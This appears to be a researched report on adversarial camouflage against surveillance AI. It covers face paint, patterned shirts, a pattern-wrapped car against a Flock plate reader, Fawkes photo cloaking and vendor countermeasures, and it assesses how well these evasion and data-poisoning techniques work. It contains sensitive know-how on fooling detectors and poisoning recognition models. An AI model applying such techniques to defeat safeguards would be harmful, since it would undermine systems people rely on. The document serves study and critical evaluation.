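In 2010 Adam Harvey, then at New York University, developed CV Dazzle, bold make-up and hair designs meant to stop software from detecting faces. The name comes from the zigzag "dazzle" paint on First World War ships. According to Assodigitale's *A Def Con un pattern inganna le telecamere Flock*, Harvey now warns that those designs no longer work.

Later designers often targeted person detectors, which draw a box around anyone in view. If the detector misses someone, the software may never try to identify them. The World Economic Forum's *This colourful picture is like an invisibility cloak for AI* (2019) describes a printed patch from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, that hid people from such detectors when they hung it around their necks. Another team printed a pattern on a T-shirt and filmed it being worn. It fooled YOLOv2, a widely used detector at the time, in 57%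 of frames, compared with 18% for the best earlier pattern. The detector still worked in the other 43%, and a camera operator may need only one of those frames.

### Painted faces in simulation and in person

In work funded by the Luxembourg Army, Borsukiewicz and colleagues looked for a single face-paint pattern that would work on anyone. A program adjusted the colour, width and angle of simple stripes and chevrons so that a face recogniser would rate two photos of the same person as less alike. The researchers tested the patterns on ten recognisers. Seven were convolutional networks, an older design that combines information from small neighbouring areas of a picture, and three were transformers, which can directly relate distant parts of a picture.

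The researchers first used GPT-5.2 to add the patterns to photographs, producing 92 images of 32 people. They then painted 20 volunteers with one random pattern and two optimised ones, and took 1,120 photos, including some without paint. The table shows how often the recognisers correctly matched photos of the same person, averaged across the paper's results for each type of model.

| Face paint | Convolutional networks, simulated | Transformers, simulated | Convolutional networks, real people | Transformers, real people |
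| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Random pattern | 86% | 94% | 94% | 98% |
| Best optimised pattern | 17% | 48% | 75% | 93% |

Across all ten models, the best pattern reduced correct matches to 26% in simulation but only to 80% on real faces. The random pattern reduced them from 99.5% to 94.9% on real faces, so about a quarter of the best pattern's effect there came from having any paint on the face. Of the three transformers, even the one used to design the best pattern still matched 91% of the painted pairs.

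The averages support the conclusion that transformers resist the patterns much better than convolutional networks, but results for individual models vary. On real faces with the best pattern, two convolutional networks scored 97% and 95%, higher than any transformer, while another scored only 49%. A wearer therefore couldn't predict much about whether a pattern would work just from knowing that a camera uses the older, convolutional type of network.

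The photos of real people were easy to match, which probably explains the gap between simulation and reality better than slight painting errors do. The researchers took all of each volunteer's photos on one day, in consistent light and at high quality. The paint lowered the photos' similarity scores, but often not below the threshold for a match. When the researchers made small changes to the patterns digitally, to test the effect of painting errors, accuracy usually changed by less than one percentage point.

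The same paint might work better against a street camera, because the pictures are poorer and a search through a large database needs a stricter match threshold to avoid naming the wrong person. Several volunteers reported that Face ID wouldn't unlock their phones while they wore an optimised pattern, and the researchers suspect a strict threshold was the reason. The study didn't include a commercial surveillance product, so it is unknown how much the paint would help in the street. The researchers say that covering the face usually gives simpler and stronger anonymity, and they present the paint as a way to make mass surveillance more expensive.

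### Weckert's shirt

Simon Weckert, a Berlin artist, designed a green and pink shirt after police installed cameras with object-recognition software outside a busy underground station in the city. In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, Koebler (2026) describes trying the shirt in front of a camera connected to a large screen. The software drew a green box around him, labelled "PERSON". The box disappeared when he held the shirt in front of himself and came back when he took it away.

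This demonstration is stronger evidence than a digital simulation, because the pattern still worked when it was printed and filmed by a live camera. But a shirt held up to the camera is flatter and faces it more directly than a shirt worn by someone walking past. The held-up shirt also covers part of the body's outline, whatever its print. A fair comparison would include an ordinary flowered shirt held in the same position.

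The detector was YOLO, an open-source program, according to PetaPixel's *This Hawaiian Shirt Tricks AI Surveillance Cameras Into Thinking You're Not Human*. Weckert had another AI program try out designs until it found one that worked. He says the strong colours mask the cues for "person" while the overlapping shapes break up the outline of the body. This explanation is plausible, but the demonstration doesn't test it or show that the shirt works on the Berlin police cameras, which may use a different model.

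### Swearingen's clothes and the wrapped Toyota

Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity professional from Kansas City, makes much broader claims. His project, noRecognition, generates patterns for clothes and vehicles. Wilmore (2026) reported in *No Recognition* that most of the work was still in simulation in June 2026, and that Swearingen hoped to test it soon in front of real cameras. On 7 August, at the Def Con hacking conference in Las Vegas, a Toyota Yaris wrapped in one of his patterns drove past a plate-reading camera made by Flock Safety, a US company that says its cameras serve more than 5,000 communities.

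Swearingen told the news site TechCrunch that the test had proved the pattern effective. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026), which draws on that interview, reports his claim that his patterns could defeat all eleven open-source detection algorithms he had tried. It adds that these include software used in systems "associated with" Flock's plate readers, Axon's police body cameras and the face-search company Clearview AI. Assodigitale, however, lists Flock readers and Axon body cameras themselves among the eleven targets, and Centrum.cz's *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách* calls all eleven production models. A vendor that builds on an open model may retrain it, change its threshold or add other checks, so a pattern that defeats the open model may not defeat the vendor's product.

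| Claim | Public evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Patterns defeat each of eleven detection algorithms | Digital tests with simulated printing and filming, and full access to the models |
| One pattern defeats all eleven | None, and Swearingen is still looking for one |
| A wrapped car passes a Flock camera undetected | One drive at Def Con, then a filmed test that worked only with the windows covered |
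| Patterns defeat Axon or Clearview products | No public test on the products |

In Fast Company's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026), Swearingen says he has solved the problem of beating a single model but is still searching for a pattern that works across many. According to Assodigitale, the project's website acknowledges that its scores come from digital tests. One of the project's targets was a detector extracted from a real installed camera, which is closer to a deployed product than an ordinary open model. The best published pattern avoided that detector in 148 of 240 tests, or 61.7% (95% confidence interval about 55% to 68%). That result came from a simulation, and the face-paint study shows that much of an effect can disappear in front of a real camera.

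The Flock test looked less impressive as more details came out. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* (2026) noted in August that it was a single test and that Donut Media, the video channel that presented the car, hadn't yet released its footage. In September, Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) described the filmed test. When the car had no wrap, the camera's software detected a vehicle with over 90% confidence. According to Swearingen, the camera doesn't save a photo if its confidence is below 75%. The camera still detected the car when only the bodywork was wrapped, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows.

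Neither Carscoops article says whether the windows were covered at Def Con. If they were, the two accounts agree. Otherwise, the same kind of wrap worked once and failed once, which would suggest that small differences in position or light decide the result.

Covering the windows enlarges the pattern, but it also hides the glass, one of the features that make a car recognizable. Plain film over the whole vehicle might therefore have had some of the same effect. Carscoops mentions no test of plain film, whereas the face-paint study included a comparison of this kind.

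Donut Media worked with Swearingen, so its test wasn't independent, although it published a result that weakened his original claim. Centrum.cz found that the project had released no raw logs and that nobody had independently audited the Def Con result. The evidence therefore supports only the claim that a completely wrapped car, which nobody could safely drive, can sometimes get past one deployed camera.

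### What a camera company can do

A pattern has to work for as long as the car or person is in view. In September 2026 hackers took down a Flock camera and gave its data to two news outlets. The Blaze's *Vandals got hold of a Flock camera* (2026), which summarises their findings, reports that the camera takes roughly 28 to 100 photos when something moves into view. Its logs covered about 50,000 vehicles and 1.6 million images, or about 32 images per vehicle.

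A pattern that hides a car in 61.7% of photos is still far from hiding it reliably. If the pattern hides the car in each photo with independent probability p, and the software checks n photos, the chance of hiding it in all of them is pⁿ. At 61.7% and 28 photos, that is about one in 750,000. To have an even chance, the pattern would need to work on 97.6% of photos. The true chance is much higher than this formula suggests, because photos taken a moment apart are very similar, so a pattern that works on one will often work on the next. Some of the photos may also be exposed for the plate alone.

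The company could also lower the 75% threshold. A car that scores 70% would then trigger the camera, but so would more shadows and signs. The Flock camera's software had already saved bumper stickers and a flag patch as number plates, and its logs contained about 27,000 errors from running out of space. A lower threshold would make both problems worse in order to catch a handful of wrapped cars.

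Checking several kinds of evidence may work better. The software on the Flock camera detects people, vehicles, bicycles and plates, while Flock's servers read the plate and identify the vehicle's model. If plate detection runs separately from vehicle detection, a wrap that hides the car may leave its plate easy to find. Carscoops reports that Flock's cameras respond to details such as wheels and heat. A company that sells face matching could look for a face even when its person detector finds nobody.

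A vendor's most direct response is to retrain its model on the patterns. To make this harder, noRecognition keeps its strongest designs off the internet and gives each garment in its limited edition a different pattern. But a vendor can buy a garment or generate similar patterns itself. Swearingen told Wilmore that a larger computer would cut his search from about seven years to three months. A vendor could probably afford much more computing, and it has its own model to test against. Retraining might protect against patterns in the same style but not help much against a new style, as with the small open model that Li and colleagues trained on camouflaged images.

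Vendors may not think the patterns are worth countering yet. Fast Company describes production runs of 50 for each type of garment, too few to affect many recordings. Neither Flock nor Axon seems to have commented publicly on the patterns. Flock did respond to the dismantled camera, saying that removing or tampering with one is illegal and that it has a policy for reporting security flaws, but it didn't address whether a pattern can fool its software.

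Finally, camouflage that works most of the time can leave its wearer more exposed than ordinary clothes would, because a vendor or the police can search for a description of the pattern. Schneier (2026), in *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras*, notes that US police departments have used Flock cameras at least hundreds of times to search for people instead of cars, with descriptions such as a man in "a black and white hat". Flock also records a car's decals and damage. A search by clothing may find nothing if the software misses the wearer in every frame. But if it detects the wearer in even one, an unusual shirt makes that record much easier to find than a plain grey top would. A unique pattern is worse, because it could link recordings from different days to the same person.

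### Rules on plates, wraps and cameras

Governments can also punish people for using camouflage, whether or not it works. Motor1's *Woman Notices Flock Cameras. Then She Does Something Drastic* describes a driver in Queens, New York, who paid $56 for two stickers meant to defeat traffic cameras. Police ticketed him after finding the film on his plate. The seller later conceded that some modern cameras might still read a plate through its product.

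Czech law doesn't directly ban wrapping a car in one of these patterns, according to Centrum.cz, but ordinary traffic rules still apply. Drivers must register a change of colour within ten days, and they may not cover a plate or make it harder to read. The windscreen must let through 75% of light and the front side windows 70%. A driver who breaks these rules can be barred from continuing the journey. The version of the Yaris that got past the Flock camera would almost certainly break the window rule, which is a safety measure unrelated to surveillance.

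Carscoops describes a clear plate sticker by the journalist Benn Jordan that confuses plate-reading software but leaves the plate readable to people. An officer behind the car might not notice the sticker, which would make enforcement harder, but a camera company could flag cars whose plates repeatedly fail to read and ask someone to look at the pictures.

Clothes are much harder to regulate this way. Cars must display a readable plate, so the law can define what counts as hiding it, but no similar rule applies to clothes. A ban on patterns that confuse software would also be difficult to write, since an ordinary floral print might confuse it by accident.

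The law can restrict the cameras instead. Assodigitale notes that since February 2025 the EU has banned police, with listed exceptions, from identifying people in public in real time by their faces or other biometric traits. The ban could protect someone in plain clothes as well as someone in a patterned hoodie. It probably doesn't cover software that detects a person lying on the ground without identifying them, and such software is one of Weckert's concerns about the new cameras.

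### A fixed pattern and changing software

A garment's pattern is fixed once printed, but vendors can update the software it has to fool. The wearer therefore commits first, whereas in evasion the vendor usually does. Flock does its identification on its own servers, so it can change that step for every camera at once, and the software on the cameras also receives updates. A 2025 Czech government contract provides for regular updates to the recognition algorithms in that country's traffic cameras, according to Centrum.cz.

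A software update can defeat a pattern by accident, as might happen when a vendor replaces its model to improve accuracy at night. If a camera received four updates a year and each had a 50% chance of defeating a particular pattern, the chance that the pattern still worked after a year would be 0.5⁴, or about 6%. The real chance of defeat per update could be much lower, particularly for old cameras with little computing power, and some weaknesses carry over from one model to the next. Nobody has published a test that followed a printed pattern through successive versions of a deployed camera's software.

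Swearingen emphasises that his patterns don't stop the camera from recording. If the operator stores the footage, a later model may find the person or car that the first one missed. For someone worried about a record of who attended a protest, the pattern has to keep working for as long as anyone keeps the video.

A patterned shirt is much cheaper to replace than a car wrap, but the wearer has to know that it has stopped working. People walking past a camera get no sign of whether the pattern fooled it, unlike those who upload an altered picture and can usually see whether the website accepted it. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, worries that people will mistakenly rely on these clothes. He argues that no one has reason to trust them without serious testing, and that even a tested pattern might fail against the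 next version of the software.

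## What have vendors done after a technique was published?

Printed patterns and photos already posted online stay the same while the software that analyses them improves. The best-documented exchange between a vendor and the makers of a camouflage tool is about posted photos. It began in 2020 and involved Microsoft's face-matching service and Fawkes, a free program from the University of Chicago.

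### Fawkes and Microsoft

A face-matching service compares a new picture with stored photos of known people. Some companies collect these photos without asking. Clearview AI scraped billions from the internet to build a face-search tool for police, according to *This tool could protect your photos from facial recognition*, an August 2020 New York Times article on ABS-CBN News.

Fawkes makes faint changes to a person's photos before they post them, which its designers call cloaking. If a company stores the cloaked photos, its system learns a false version of the person's face and should fail to recognise them in an ordinary picture, such as one from a security camera. In the designers' example, a system that learned the actress Gwyneth Paltrow's face from cloaked photos would associate her with some of the features of the actor Patrick Dempsey.

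*Fawkes*, published in February 2020, reported 100% success against services from Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++). The researchers trained each service on cloaked photos of a person, then tested it on unaltered photos of the same person. When Vice approached the vendors before the tool came out, Amazon didn't respond, and Microsoft and Megvii declined to be interviewed. Anil Jain, a biometrics researcher at Michigan State University, predicted that vendors would modify their algorithms if many people took up cloaking.

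The team released Fawkes in July 2020. Six months later, two students, Janssen and Carton (2021), tested it on Microsoft's service for their paper *An exploration of the suitability of Fawkes for practical applications*. They took 101 photos of one of themselves, cloaked 70, and gave those to the service along with photos of 40 other people. They then tested the service on the remaining 31 photos, which they left unaltered.

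| Photos the service learned from | Test photos identified, of 31 | Average confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not cloaked | 31 | 96.6% |
| Weakest cloak | 31 | 93.1% |
| Medium cloak | 31 | 88.9% |
| Strongest cloak | 31 | 79.3% |

The service identified every photo in every test, but the cloaks lowered its confidence. With the strongest cloak, no photo scored above about 89%, so a customer who accepted only matches above 90% would have missed all 31. But that cloak also left blue spots on the face that could look like bruises, which few people would want in a profile picture.

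This replication covered one person, and the students hadn't tried the same photos on the service in 2020. The result shows that Fawkes failed in January 2021, but not that Microsoft had changed anything. The Fawkes team had better evidence of a change, because cloaked photos that had previously fooled the service stopped working. In a statement on 28 January 2021, which Janssen and Carton quote, the team reported a significant change to the model behind the service. The team's experiments seemed to indicate that Microsoft had trained the model "to lower the efficacy of the specific version of Fawkes" then in circulation.

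By May the team sounded less sure. "We don't know what happened," Emily Wenger, one of the designers, said in *How to stop AI from recognizing your face in selfies*, an MIT Technology Review article. According to the article, Microsoft may have changed its algorithm, or the service may have received so many cloaked photos that it learned to recognise them. The article also describes the original commercial test as a small experiment with 50 images.

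Microsoft doesn't appear to have confirmed either explanation or said publicly that it responded to Fawkes. The claim that it retrained its model against the tool is therefore the Fawkes team's inference from outside the company.

Microsoft released new face models around that time. One, published in 2021, improved matching in general and for people wearing face masks, according to Microsoft's *Specify a face recognition model*. Another, which finds faces in a picture before the service matches them, came out in February 2021, after the team's statement. An ordinary upgrade could have weakened the cloaks by accident, but no public evidence links either model to Fawkes.

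The Fawkes team released version 1.0 in April 2021, about three months after its statement, and reported that the tool worked against Microsoft again. By then people had downloaded Fawkes more than 500,000 times. The team last updated it in May 2022, according to BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* (2026), although it was still available in early 2026.

### Clearview's reply

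Clearview responded much faster, and in public. In August 2020 its chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, told the New York Times that Fawkes hadn't interfered with the company's app when he tried it. He was repeating an experiment by the newspaper's reporter, who had uploaded an original and a cloaked photo of herself to Facebook. Facebook tagged her only in the original.

Fawkes was meant to poison the stored photos so that a system would fail to recognise an unaltered one. Both experiments instead tested evasion, by checking whether a cloaked photo could be matched to a face already in the system.

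Ton-That also addressed poisoning, saying that Clearview could use cloaked photos to get better at reading altered images, and that it was almost certainly too late for cloaking because billions of unaltered photos were already online.

Ben Zhao, one of the professors behind Fawkes, rejected both in a reply published by his department, UChicago CS. He argued that training on cloaked photos would corrupt Clearview's model, because the company couldn't tell which photos of a person were cloaked. He also said that nearly all of the billions of old photos showed other people, so they made no difference to any one user, and that a user's cloaked photos would eventually outnumber the user's old ones.

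Posting more cloaked photos than unaltered ones may not be enough. Vice, citing the Fawkes paper, reported that success fell to 39% when less than 85% of a person's photos were cloaked. To reach 85%, someone with 100 unaltered photos online would have to post about 567 cloaked ones. The paper also reported success above 80% with half the photos unaltered, but this required an additional decoy identity.

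### Why the vendor can wait

Someone who uploads a disguised picture to get past a moderation service can try a better disguise if the vendor improves its model, but someone who has posted a cloaked photo can't improve the cloak on a copy that a company already has. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) uses this difference as its main argument against cloaking.

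A typical large face-matching system uses a model, g, that turns a photo into a list of numbers. To identify a new photo x, it finds the stored photo i with the smallest distance

‖g(x) − g(xᵢ + δᵢ)‖

and returns the name attached to it. Here xᵢ is the original version of the stored photo and δᵢ is the cloak, which is zero for most people's photos. Cloaking works if it moves all of a person's stored photos so far from their real face that someone else's photo is closer.

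A person has to choose a cloak before posting a photo, but the company can replace its model whenever it likes and run the stored photos through the new one. The cloak must therefore work against every model the company will use for as long as the person's face stays recognisable. That can be a long time, since a system that has learned someone's face at 20 can reliably recognise them at 30.

A better cloak doesn't protect photos that a company already has. Suppose a company finds a way to get past the cloak on photos someone posted in 2020, and a better tool comes out in 2021. The company can ignore that person's photos from 2021 onwards and keep using the ones from 2020. Wenger called the contest with Microsoft a "cat-and-mouse arms race", but Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that, for this reason, it can't be one.

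The company also has better information than the user. It can download and study the cloaking tool, while the user usually can't test the company's private model and never learns whether the cloak worked.

Florian Tramèr, who worked on the paper, told the Chicago Maroon that nobody can guarantee how well a change to a posted photo will work a year later. He contrasted this with wearing a mask at an airport that uses face recognition, where a traveller can bring a better mask every year.

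### What retraining, detection and waiting achieved

To test the argument, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues used more than 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities. They cloaked all the photos the company would store of one celebrity, then measured how often the system gave the wrong name for unaltered photos. They repeated this with 20 celebrities and averaged the results. They tested the original Fawkes, Fawkes 1.0, and LowKey, a similar tool that researchers at the University of Maryland released in January 2021.

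| Face model | Stored photos | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WebFace, an older model | Not cloaked | 8% |
| WebFace | Cloaked with one of the three tools | 55% to 77% |
| WebFace, retrained on cloaked photos | Cloaked with one of the three tools | No higher than for the average person |
| Celeb1M, which Fawkes 1.0 targets | All cloaked with Fawkes 1.0 | 100% |
| Celeb1M | Half with the original Fawkes, half with 1.0 | 6% |
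| CLIP, without training on faces | Cloaked with LowKey | 29% |
| CLIP, with training on faces | Cloaked with LowKey | 16% |

For the retraining test, the researchers ran photos of up to 265 other celebrities through the cloaking tools and trained the model to recognise each person in both the cloaked and original photos. This protected the model against cloaks on people it hadn't seen during retraining, and also worked on a separate collection of 150 celebrities.

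That result answers Zhao's objection. A company can make its own cloaked copies of photos it knows are clean, so it doesn't need to know which of its scraped photos are cloaked.

Retraining worked much better here than it usually does against camouflage because the cloaks on stored photos can't change in response. The model has to resist only the changes that already exist, whereas in adversarial training the attacker can design new ones against the retrained model.

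The researchers protected the system by combining MagFace, a highly accurate model, with a retrained model that ran only when MagFace's confidence was low. Fewer than 2% of clean photos went through both models, and overall accuracy on clean photos was at least as high as with MagFace alone.

A company can also try to find and discard the cloaked photos. The researchers trained a detector on photos of 25 people and tested it on photos of 20 others. At the strongest Fawkes setting, it caught 99.8% of the cloaked photos, and 99.8% of the photos it flagged were in fact cloaked.

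Half of the test photos were cloaked, which implies a false alarm rate of about 0.2%. If only one scraped photo in 1,000 were cloaked, about two thirds of the flags would be wrong. That might be a serious problem for a moderation service, but here the company would lose only 0.2% of its clean photos. Discarding flagged photos helps only if the company also has at least one clean photo of the same person. The researchers also warn that police might take an interest in people whose photos the detector flags.

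A detector trained on photos cloaked with one tool didn't always recognise photos cloaked with another. A detector trained on Fawkes caught 99.8% of photos cloaked with LowKey, but one trained on LowKey caught only 44% of those cloaked with Fawkes. A company would do best to train its detector on every public tool, which is easy as long as the tools are free.

The simplest option was to wait for a better model. The original Fawkes had little effect on any model except WebFace, which it was built to fool. Version 1.0 also fooled several other established models, but it failed against MagFace, which had come out the month before. LowKey still fooled MagFace. It did much worse against a face matcher that the researchers built from CLIP, a general image model that OpenAI released in the same month as LowKey. (They knew of no commercial face matcher based on CLIP, so this was a test of what a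 company could do, not of a product.)

In the table, Fawkes version 1.0 gave complete protection against Celeb1M when it cloaked every photo, but almost none when half the photos had the older cloak. Updating the tool therefore couldn't restore protection for people who had already posted photos cloaked with the older version.

### How quickly do altered pictures stop working?

The same researchers tested whether altered pictures lose their effect over time in tasks other than face matching. They altered ordinary photographs to fool four models from around 2015, then tried them on later models whose training took no account of the alterations.

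| Model and year | Correct on clean photos | Correct on altered photos |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-101, 2015 | 76% | 8% |
| Dual Path Networks, 2017 | 80% | 25% |
| WSL-ResNeXt, 2018 | 85% | 49% |
| ViT-16, 2020 | 83% | 57% |

Even the best model in 2020 lost 26 percentage points to the old alterations, so the researchers' description of them as nearly ineffective against later models is too strong. Progress also wasn't steady. Two other models from 2019 and 2020 got only 34% and 38% of the altered photos right, so a company that upgraded to one of those would have gained less than from the 2018 model.

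Still, the trend favours whoever can wait. It also fits the 2026 results of Jia and colleagues, who found that newer OpenAI vision-language models resisted an older attack better but remained vulnerable to a new one. An uploader can switch to the new attack, but a photo cloaked in 2020 will always carry an attack from that year.

The face experiments used tidy collections of celebrity photos, with the faces already cropped and aligned, and only one person at a time cloaked their photos. This may have made the company's task easier than it would be in practice. But the researchers counted only the system's first guess, while police might accept a list of 50 candidates.

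They also assumed that the person had cloaked every photo, which favours the cloaking tools. A single unaltered photo greatly reduced the protection, because the matching formula needs only one stored photo close to the person's real face, however many misleading ones are stored with it. Most adults already have such a photo online, and a company can look for it among pictures posted before 2020, when nobody was using these tools.

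Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggest that a tool might resist retraining if it altered each user's photos in a different, secret way. A company might then be unable to use one user's cloaked photos to train a model that recognises another's. The researchers leave the design of such a tool as an open problem, and it would still be vulnerable to a company that waited for a better model.

### The 2026 re-evaluation

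Researchers have continued to develop tools for hiding faces in photos, and often report success rates above 90%. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, November 2026) showed that much of this success came from unrealistic tests.

Before a deployed system compares two faces, it aligns them. It finds the face in each photo, locates five points such as the eyes, then rotates, resizes and crops the photo so that every face is in the same position. Most tests of privacy tools skip alignment and just shrink the whole photo. Parlayıcı and colleagues examined 13 methods published since 2021 and found that only one, among the oldest, aligned faces as a real system would.

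The researchers ran already altered photos through both procedures. A standard alteration hid the person in 55% of photos when the test shrank the whole picture, but in only 24% after alignment. The success rate of an alteration concentrated on the face fell less, from 93% to 86%. On three newer face models that weren't used to design the alterations, the standard alteration's success rate fell from 41% to 2%, and the concentrated one's fell from 76% to 35%.

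Resizing caused most of the loss, and cropping caused little of it. Alignment makes the face about 1.28 times larger than shrinking the whole photo does, so the model samples the alteration at different points. The standard alteration was extremely sensitive to this change. On one model, moving the sampling points by half a pixel of the shrunken picture cut its success rate from 66% to 10.5%.

This offers another possible explanation for the change at Microsoft. By updating the software that finds and aligns faces, a vendor could defeat some existing alterations without retraining the matching model or even knowing the alterations exist. Parlayıcı and colleagues tested other alterations, not Fawkes, so their results show only that such an accident is possible.

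Designing alterations to account for alignment recovered most of the loss. LowKey had already done this in 2021, but later methods did not. The researchers compared both kinds of design on two commercial services, using about 100 photos on each. Each percentage is the share of altered photos that the service failed to match to the person.

| Alteration | Lab test without alignment | Lab test with alignment | Face++ | Amazon Rekognition |
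| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 72% | 13% | 13% | 8% |
| Standard, designed for alignment | 76% | 65% | 57% | 54% |
| Concentrated on the face | 100% | 72% | 62% | 18% |
| Concentrated, designed for alignment | 99% | 99% | 89% | 74% |

The usual laboratory test greatly overstated how well the first and third alterations would work on commercial products. But the other two rows show that neither vendor had closed the underlying weakness. Six years after the Fawkes paper, Amazon's service still failed to match about three quarters of the photos with the most effective alteration. (The concentrated alteration is the researchers' own earlier work, although they didn't count it as a contribution of this paper.)

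Amazon's result depends heavily on the match threshold the customer sets. The table uses 80 out of 100, the threshold Amazon documents for a match. At a threshold of 10, the most effective alteration hid only 21% of photos, and at 90 it hid 78%. None of the 300 pairs of different people that the researchers compared scored above 10, but 300 pairs are far too few to show how many innocent people a low threshold would wrongly match in a search through millions of faces.

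The thresholds in the laboratory studies were also wrong. Ten of the 13 methods used the same four thresholds, which were supposed to falsely match 1% of pairs of different people. In tests without alignment, they falsely matched 2.3% to 5.4%. This inflated the results of tools meant to make one person match another. With corrected thresholds, the success rates of two such tools fell from about 30% to about 14%.

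These tests measured whether a service could match an altered photo on the day of the test. None checked the same photo against later versions of the service, so even the 89% and 74% figures don't measure how long the protection would last.

### What vendors tell their customers

An improved model doesn't automatically protect every customer. Microsoft lets customers choose when to move to a newer face-recognition model, but moving requires them to create new lists of stored faces, because a list works only with the model that created it. A customer with millions of stored faces might reasonably put this off. An old trick could therefore fail in tests of Microsoft's newest model but still work against customers who haven't moved.

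OpenAI continuously upgrades its moderation service, which avoids this delay but makes it harder for an outsider to tell which version was used in an earlier test.

Microsoft announces new face models and their general benefits. For example, it credits the February 2021 detection model with better results on small and rotated faces. Customers can see from this why they might upgrade, but not whether the upgrade stops a particular published attack. Vendors have some reason to be vague, since a detailed account of a fix could help people get around it. But they could still publish the share of altered images that the old and new models get wrong, without describing the fix.

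Customers mostly have to add other checks themselves. They set their own thresholds and decide which images their staff review. This is reasonable for a large platform with its own moderation team, but a small shop may have bought the service because it has nobody to review images.

Vendors can also restrict who uses a service. Since June 2022, customers have needed Microsoft's approval to identify or verify faces (Microsoft, *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for Facial Recognition*, 2022). The stated purpose was responsible use, not resistance to camouflage, but the rule also makes it harder for evaders to practise on the service and for independent researchers to test it. Two students could test Fawkes on Microsoft's free plan in January 2021, but today they would have to apply for approval first.

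### Does a fooled model count as a security flaw?

Software companies have well-established procedures for security flaws. A researcher reports the flaw privately, the company fixes it, and the researcher may receive a reward. These procedures don't suit camouflage well because a single faulty line of code may not be what caused a picture to be mislabelled.

Google's 2023 criteria for rewarding reports about AI covered altered inputs that reliably fooled a security control in an exploitable way, but excluded wrong labels with no plausible route to harm. Microsoft's severity guide for AI flaws also covers altered inputs that make a model give wrong answers. OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which started in 2023, excluded problems with the content of a model's answers because OpenAI didn't consider them separate bugs that a programmer could fix directly.

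Under rules like Google's, much depends on what the customer uses the labels for. The same altered picture could be harmless in a photo-sorting app but expose a serious flaw in an identity-checking system. The vendor may not know which kind of system its customers have built.

Rendering mismatches fit the usual procedure better because they come from a specific step in the software. Microsoft considered the AlphaDog transparency flaw for a bounty, and a social media platform paid one for the high-dynamic-range flaw. But the later retest of AlphaDog showed that accepting a report doesn't guarantee a fix everywhere.

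### Legal duties and official guidance

Unlike voluntary reporting rules, the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to exploit their weaknesses. It specifically mentions poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. This requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU moved to postpone it to December 2027 for uses such as identifying people by their faces at a distance.

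Ordinary content moderation isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so this duty wouldn't directly cover most of the services in the 2026 moderation audit. The Act also doesn't set a maximum attack success rate or a deadline for fixing a published weakness, so a vendor could argue that it had taken appropriate measures even if some attacks still worked.

The duty could also work against people who cloak their photos. Fawkes works by poisoning training data, which the law requires vendors to prevent. A company with a lawful right to use the photos might therefore have a legal reason to make its system resistant to cloaking.

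NIST's guidance is voluntary. Its 2025 taxonomy of attacks describes the design of countermeasures as ad hoc and fallible, and warns that making a model more robust can reduce its accuracy. This description fits the evidence, but it gives customers little basis for demanding more from a vendor than honest testing.

Limits on the use of face recognition may matter more than technical standards to people who want to avoid it. In June 2020, a month before the release of Fawkes, Microsoft announced that it wouldn't sell face recognition to US police departments until strong regulation grounded in human rights was in place. Such a restriction protects people whose photos are already online, which cloaking can't do. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that legislation is the only hope for these users. Wenger wanted both laws and tools, because some people will always break the law.

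### How long does a fix take?

There is little public information on how long vendors take to respond. Even in the Fawkes case, the paper reported success in February 2020 and the team reported a change in January 2021, so Microsoft could have made the change at any point in those 11 months. If Microsoft was responding to the tool's release, it took at most about six months.

That would be quick compared with the response to AlphaDog. Xia and Chen presented the transparency flaw in February 2025, and 21 months later the moderation services of Google, Amazon and Microsoft still missed every test image. These two cases are too different to average, and both are known because researchers happened to repeat a test. A vendor that quietly fixed a flaw within a week would probably not appear in the public record.

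Outsiders could fill much of this gap cheaply. If a research group sent the same 100 altered images to a service every month, it could date a fix to within a month. At the 2023 prices of $1 to $1.50 per 1,000 queries, each test would cost at most 15 cents. The group would also need to send some new variants of the alteration, and unaltered copies to check that the service could still recognise the content.
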